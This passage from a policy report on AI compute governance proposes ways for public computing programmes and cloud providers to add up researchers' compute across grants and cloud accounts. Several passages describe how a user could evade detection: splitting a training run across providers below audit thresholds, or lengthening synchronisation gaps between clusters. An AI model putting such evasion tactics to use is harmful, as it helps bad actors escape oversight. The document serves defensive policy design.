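A miner earns a little from every hour of computing, so he always wants more. Parks mined for about eight months and Ho for about four, and both used so much computing that the providers could hardly miss it. But someone who wants to retrain an open-weight model for a harmful purpose can stop after one successful run and may need only 300 GPU-hours, which would not stand out in anyone's usage records.

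The known cases prove that people will invent companies and purposes to get computing, and that cloud providers will believe them. The cases can't show how many people have done the same for harmful AI work, because they include only people who were noticed. A careful person who used one small account and paid the bill would not be among them.

Speed is another difference. According to Clubic, Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a distillation campaign began. A public programme would need to act almost as quickly to stop the 300 GPU-hour job, which takes three hours on 100 GPUs.

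Public programmes are more likely to face cryptocurrency mining than any of this, but mining is less serious. Parks mined about 28 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing. At that rate, a 10,000-hour Gateway grant, worth $20,000 at $2 per hour, would yield about $5,500. The yield is probably lower now, because Ethereum, one of his main sources of income, stopped using mining in September 2022. Mining might still tempt a student with spare hours, but ordinary usage monitoring should catch most such cases.

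The distillation campaigns are the better guide to what a serious AI developer would do. The companies behind them could afford to pay for Claude, but Anthropic wouldn't sell to them. By contrast, almost anyone can rent GPU-hours for now, so a malicious user with money has little reason to write a proposal to UKRI. If commercial providers start refusing more customers, a team that can't rent advanced chips under its own name would have a good reason to set up a small European company and ask for a Fast Lane grant.

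## Sharing allocation records between programmes and cloud providers

A programme that adds up a research group's grants will still miss any computing the group gets elsewhere. In the United States, ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot already keep their records in one database and publish who leads each project, so they could close part of this gap without a new law. Cloud companies would be much harder to include because they have commercial reasons to keep customer records private and a grant programme can't make them share.

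### One researcher, four suppliers

Suppose a computer scientist at an American university is training a chemistry model. No single grant is big enough, so she combines three with rented computing. Nothing about this is improper. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* advises researchers that a NAIRR project can run in parallel with work under ACCESS.

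| Source | Amount | H100-hours | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Discover grant | 1.5 million credits | 11,700 | ACCESS staff; the project is also on a public list |
| NAIRR research grant | 20,000 H100-hours | 20,000 | NAIRR staff; the project is also on a public list |
| Energy Department discretionary grant | 10,000 node-hours on Frontier | 15,000 | The computing centre |
| Cloud account | $60,000 at $2 per GPU-hour | 30,000 | The cloud company and whoever pays the bill |
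| Total | | 76,700 | The researcher |

Her total is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the 70,000-hour limit used in earlier examples, but her largest single source provides less than half of that limit. She would probably disclose her other sources to any programme that asked, but ACCESS asks about a team's other computers only at the Maximize level.

Some of the Energy Department's records are public. One of its computing centres publishes the node-hours of each INCITE project, but those awards are far larger than hers, and a small discretionary grant may be harder to find.

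A researcher's cloud hours would be easier to trace if they came as public credits. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2024) described plans to bring the NAIRR pilot into CloudBank, which distributes and manages cloud credits for researchers. No programme has a record of the hours a researcher buys directly with a university credit card.

### One database, separate views

ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot both use XRAS, software in which researchers submit requests, reviewers judge them and staff record the awards. The Texas Advanced Computing Center and several other organisations are also clients (ACCESS, *XRAS*). Hart (2024), one of the system's developers, reports that a single database holds every client's records and that his team set up the pilot's version in about a week.

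Staff at each client organisation appear to see only its own records. ACCESS promises administrators a history of users and their requests "at your site" and describes a search tool that finds requests "in your system". Neither description suggests that an ACCESS officer could look up the chemistry researcher's NAIRR grant.

This separation is deliberate. Hart reports that prospective clients worried about who would have access to their data, and a formal agreement now covers each client's use of the system. Clients can build their own application pages, but those pages reach the database only through an interface that limits what they can read and change.

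The technical obstacle to a combined total is therefore fairly small. The ACCESS team that develops XRAS also works on the NAIRR pilot, and it already writes new reports when clients ask for them. The team would need permission from both programmes and a reliable way to match people. NAIRR users log in with an ORCID iD, a free personal number that identifies a researcher across publications and grants. ACCESS accepts ORCID logins too, but it also accepts many others, so some of its records may have no ORCID iD to match.

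In 2024 Hart also planned a version of XRAS that would let a machine's operator exchange allocation records with more than one programme. It was meant to send each programme the right data about that machine. Hart did not mention adding up an applicant's grants.

The new NAIRR operations centre could fill the gap, though the NSF hasn't asked it to. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for proposals to run the centre, specifies a portal where researchers can request computing and outsiders can view abstracts, fields and institutions. The required features don't include a total for each applicant or a record of grants from other programmes.

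Bruch reports that the portal will build on software from the Texas centre, so it is unclear whether NAIRR requests will stay on XRAS. The operators must submit a plan for handling allocations within 12 months of the award, or by around September 2027, and finish any handover a year later. A shared record would be much easier to include in that plan than to add to a finished system.

### Public lists as a registry

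An officer without access to another programme's database can still look for projects on its website. Feldman's *ACCESS Introduces a New Project Search Tool* describes a public search that covers every project using ACCESS resources. The NAIRR Pilot told applicants in 2024 that it would post each supported project's title and abstract, along with the lead researcher's name and affiliation.

Checking these lists would take little time. The pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, or about 360 a year. Searching for all of them on the ACCESS list would take 60 hours a year, at ten minutes each.

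CSET, an outside group, calculated compute for its 2024 estimate from the hours and machines listed on the NAIRR pilot's public page of current projects. But the public lists leave out most members of a team, so a search for the chemistry researcher's name finds nothing if her postdoc leads the NAIRR project.

ORCID profiles are another public record. Hart explains that XRAS can add an awarded project to a researcher's profile and update it when the project receives more time. The programme chooses which types of project to post, and the researcher has to give permission. Using these profiles would save honest applicants some typing, but someone who wanted to hide a grant would refuse permission.

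Europe and Britain have a similar gap between programmes. EuroHPC JU allocates its own share of the time on its supercomputers, and the countries that help pay for them allocate the rest. A Czech team could therefore hold grants from both EuroHPC JU and its national centre, perhaps on the same machine. In Britain, a physicist might have time on both AIRR and DiRAC. Canada should have less of a problem because one organisation runs the national competition.

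### What a shared record would need

XRAS already stores much of what a registry would need. A sample record from XSEDE for a year-long ACCESS Discover project lists the project's dates, status and unit, and the amounts allocated, used and remaining. The team had used none of its 322,357 credits.

The illustrative registry below adds identifiers and a common unit. It has one entry for each grant.

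| Field | What staff would enter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | ORCID iDs of the leader, co-leaders and head of the group | Names are often shared or misspelled |
| Organisation | ROR identifier, or company number | Links a university's different names and departments |
| Programme and grant number | The programme that made the award | Gives other staff someone to telephone |
| Dates and status | Start, end, open or closed | Determines whether the grant still counts |
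| Original amount | Awarded and used, in hours or credits | Lets staff check the conversion |
| Common amount | Awarded and used, in H100-hours | Lets staff add up different machines |
| Model number | A number for each model trained or modified | Links grants that continue the same model |

The Research Organization Registry (ROR) gives research organisations permanent identifiers. Start-ups often won't have one, so they would use a company number instead. Anyone can register for an ORCID iD, and a dishonest applicant could register twice, so the programme should record the iD only after it has verified the applicant's identity and employer.

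Only the programme that made the award should record it. If the machine's operator also recorded it, the same hours would count twice.

Allocations officers at member programmes could query the registry only about people named on an open application, and the system would log every query. Applicants could see their own entries and ask for corrections. The registry would delete names 24 months after a grant closed, to match the period suggested earlier for a group's running total. It would keep the model number and hours, since a model's total never expires.

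The registry shouldn't contain passport details, refusals or the results of misuse reviews. If it listed refusals, a specialist who wrongly refused a project at one programme would damage the applicant's chances at all of them.

### A database or a yes-or-no answer

The simplest way to run such a registry is as a central database that every officer can read. Staff could see which projects make up a total and spot errors quickly. But every member programme could also see what every research group is doing, and a single break-in would expose all the records.

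A query service would reveal less. Suppose ACCESS is considering the chemistry researcher's request for 11,700 hours under a 70,000-hour limit. The officer needs to know only whether the researcher's other computing exceeds 58,300 hours. It comes to 65,000, so the service returns yes, and the officer asks the researcher for details.

The service has to add up the hours before it answers, because NAIRR, the Energy Department and the cloud company would each truthfully say no if the officer asked them separately. An independent body could collect the figures and add them up. Cryptographic methods can also let several organisations calculate a total without showing one another their numbers, but they would be harder to set up.

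Officers shouldn't be free to choose the number in the question, because they could then halve the range of possible totals each time they asked and find any total up to 131,000 hours exactly in 17 questions. Fixing the number at the tier limit minus the current request would prevent this.

Public lists need no new organisation, but they reveal projects to everyone and don't give officers a reliable total. They work best as a first step for academic grants, which programmes already publish. A query service suits companies better because it can include their computing hours without revealing them to competitors.

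### The 2026 proposal to audit cloud providers

A proposal for American export controls would produce the missing cloud records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes audits of how much compute a cloud company supplies to each customer. The audits are meant for a possible future rule that would limit how much compute foreign buyers of American chips could sell to non-US customers.

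The provider would collect its records of which machines each customer used and what it billed them for. It would then calculate the FLOP for each of a customer's jobs with the formula used for grants, add them up, and check the total against the hours it had billed. Twice a year, it would send the totals to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to an approved auditor. The department would have to set up a system for approving auditors, since none exists.

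These figures could be more accurate than an allocations officer's estimates, because a cloud company may have measured utilisation. If it hasn't, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a standard figure or estimate utilisation from the electricity the chips used.

Half-yearly reports arrive too late for deciding which checks a grant needs. A customer running 100 GPUs continuously would pass 70,000 GPU-hours in 29 days and could use about 438,000 before the report was due. The reports would work better as a later check on what applicants had declared.

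Avellar and Grunewald think the audits would probably need a system for providers to share information, because a customer could split its work between several of them. Suppose a customer rents 100 H100s for 400 hours from each of two companies. Each company calculates 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, and neither knows that the total is 1.1 × 10²³.

Sharing the reports wouldn't necessarily reveal this. To limit the intrusion, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only customers who use more than a set number of GPU-hours per quarter. If that number were 50,000, neither company in the example would report its 40,000 hours, so there would be no reports to combine. The providers would have to share records of customers well below the level that matters.

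Providers could also look for signs that two clusters are training the same model. Such clusters have to exchange updates, and Kryś and colleagues suggest monitoring how much data a cluster sends and to which internet addresses. But the machines that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a team could make the gaps longer to hide the pattern. Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information.

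Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, but say these ratings are their own judgement and have not been tested empirically. They acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, so no compute total would reveal them, however many providers took part.

### Banks and DNA suppliers

Avellar and Grunewald take their model for sharing from section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which covers American financial institutions. Banks that register with FinCEN may exchange information about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism. The law protects them from lawsuits over this sharing if they follow its conditions. Taking part is voluntary, and banks don't have to answer the questions they receive.

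The scheme's clearest achievement is that it lets competitors discuss a named customer without breaking a duty of confidentiality. It is harder to say how much crime the scheme has stopped, because a useful tip is likely to end up in a suspicious activity report, which the bank must keep secret, and Avellar and Grunewald give no results.

Sharing under Section 314(b) also starts with a suspicion, whereas a compute registry would have to include everyone. A bank that notices strange transfers can ask another bank about them. An allocations officer looking at the chemistry researcher's Discover request would see nothing strange and have no reason to ask. A scheme modelled on Section 314(b) would help staff investigate suspected splitting, but it wouldn't calculate running totals.

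Companies that make DNA to order face a problem closer to that of a split training run. Many compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. A buyer can try to evade this check by ordering short pieces from several suppliers and joining them, so that no supplier sees the whole sequence.

One response is for every supplier to screen shorter pieces, so that it can recognise a dangerous fragment without seeing other suppliers' customer records. However, very short pieces also match many harmless genes, and someone would still have to compare orders across companies to spot a dangerous set of pieces that look harmless individually.

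Compute programmes can copy the first approach more easily than the second. Asking about pathogen data or a restricted model can identify a worrying project from one small grant. But a grant's GPU-hours can't reveal that it is part of a split training run, because 10,000 hours from such a run look the same as 10,000 hours from any other work. Compute records therefore have to be complete to be useful, whereas a DNA supplier can catch some dangerous orders on its own.

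### Privacy, secrecy and mistakes

European data protection law would allow a limited registry more readily than a broad one. Public bodies may handle personal data for a defined public task, but they should collect only what the task requires. People also have the right to see and correct their records. Relying on applicants' consent would be a mistake, because someone who needs the computing can hardly refuse. Sending European researchers' records to an American programme would usually require further legal safeguards, so a first version should stay within one jurisdiction.

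Cloud companies worry that rivals could use a list of their customers and computing hours to decide whom to approach with a discount. Competition authorities are also suspicious when competitors exchange such current information. An independent query service would avoid most of these problems because the companies would never see one another's figures. Start-ups would still have to trust whoever ran it, since a sudden rise in computing use can reveal that a company is training a new model.

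Mistaken matches would be common if staff relied on names. If 2% of the pilot's 360 teams a year shared a leader's name with an unrelated ACCESS project, staff would wrongly link about seven teams a year. One phone call would clear up each case, provided that staff always questioned the team about a match before refusing it. ORCID iDs would prevent most of these errors.

Some researchers might avoid public AI computers if they thought a record would follow them. People who test how easily a model's safeguards fail have particular reason to worry, because their work looks alarming in a one-line summary. Leaving misuse findings out of the registry would help. So would a written rule that the registry can be used only to decide which checks apply, although a later government could change that rule.

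Some companies and countries will always stay out of the registry, and anyone determined to avoid it could rent from them. The totals would therefore mostly cover people who weren't trying to hide. They would still be useful to a programme, because honest groups are the most likely to pass a limit by accident, and their large projects may deserve a specialist's attention anyway.

### What programmes could build now

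The easiest step is to add a question to the application form: "What other computing, from any source, has gone or will go into this model?" Hart notes that XRAS lets administrators add such questions without extra development work. The model clause in the section on banking covers only requests to the same programme, so it would need a sentence extending it to other programmes and cloud accounts. Staff could then check the answers against public award lists.

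ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot could go further by agreeing to produce a joint report that matches ORCID iDs and adds up each group's hours. They would probably have to amend the agreement that covers the pilot's data and tell applicants about the new use. For the chemistry researcher, the report would count 31,700 of her 76,700 hours. Adding the Energy Department's records would raise the total to 46,700, still below the limit, so the programme would depend on her own answer to learn about the other 30,000 hours, which are in the cloud.

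An invoice would confirm that answer, but no document can prove that an applicant has no other cloud account. Checking that would require the providers' records. As of July 2026, US export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Commerce Department can already attach conditions on cloud use to some chip exports, and a bill before Congress would give it clearer powers over remote access. Both are aimed at foreign access to American chips, so neither would give a grant programme the right to see what a domestic researcher rents.
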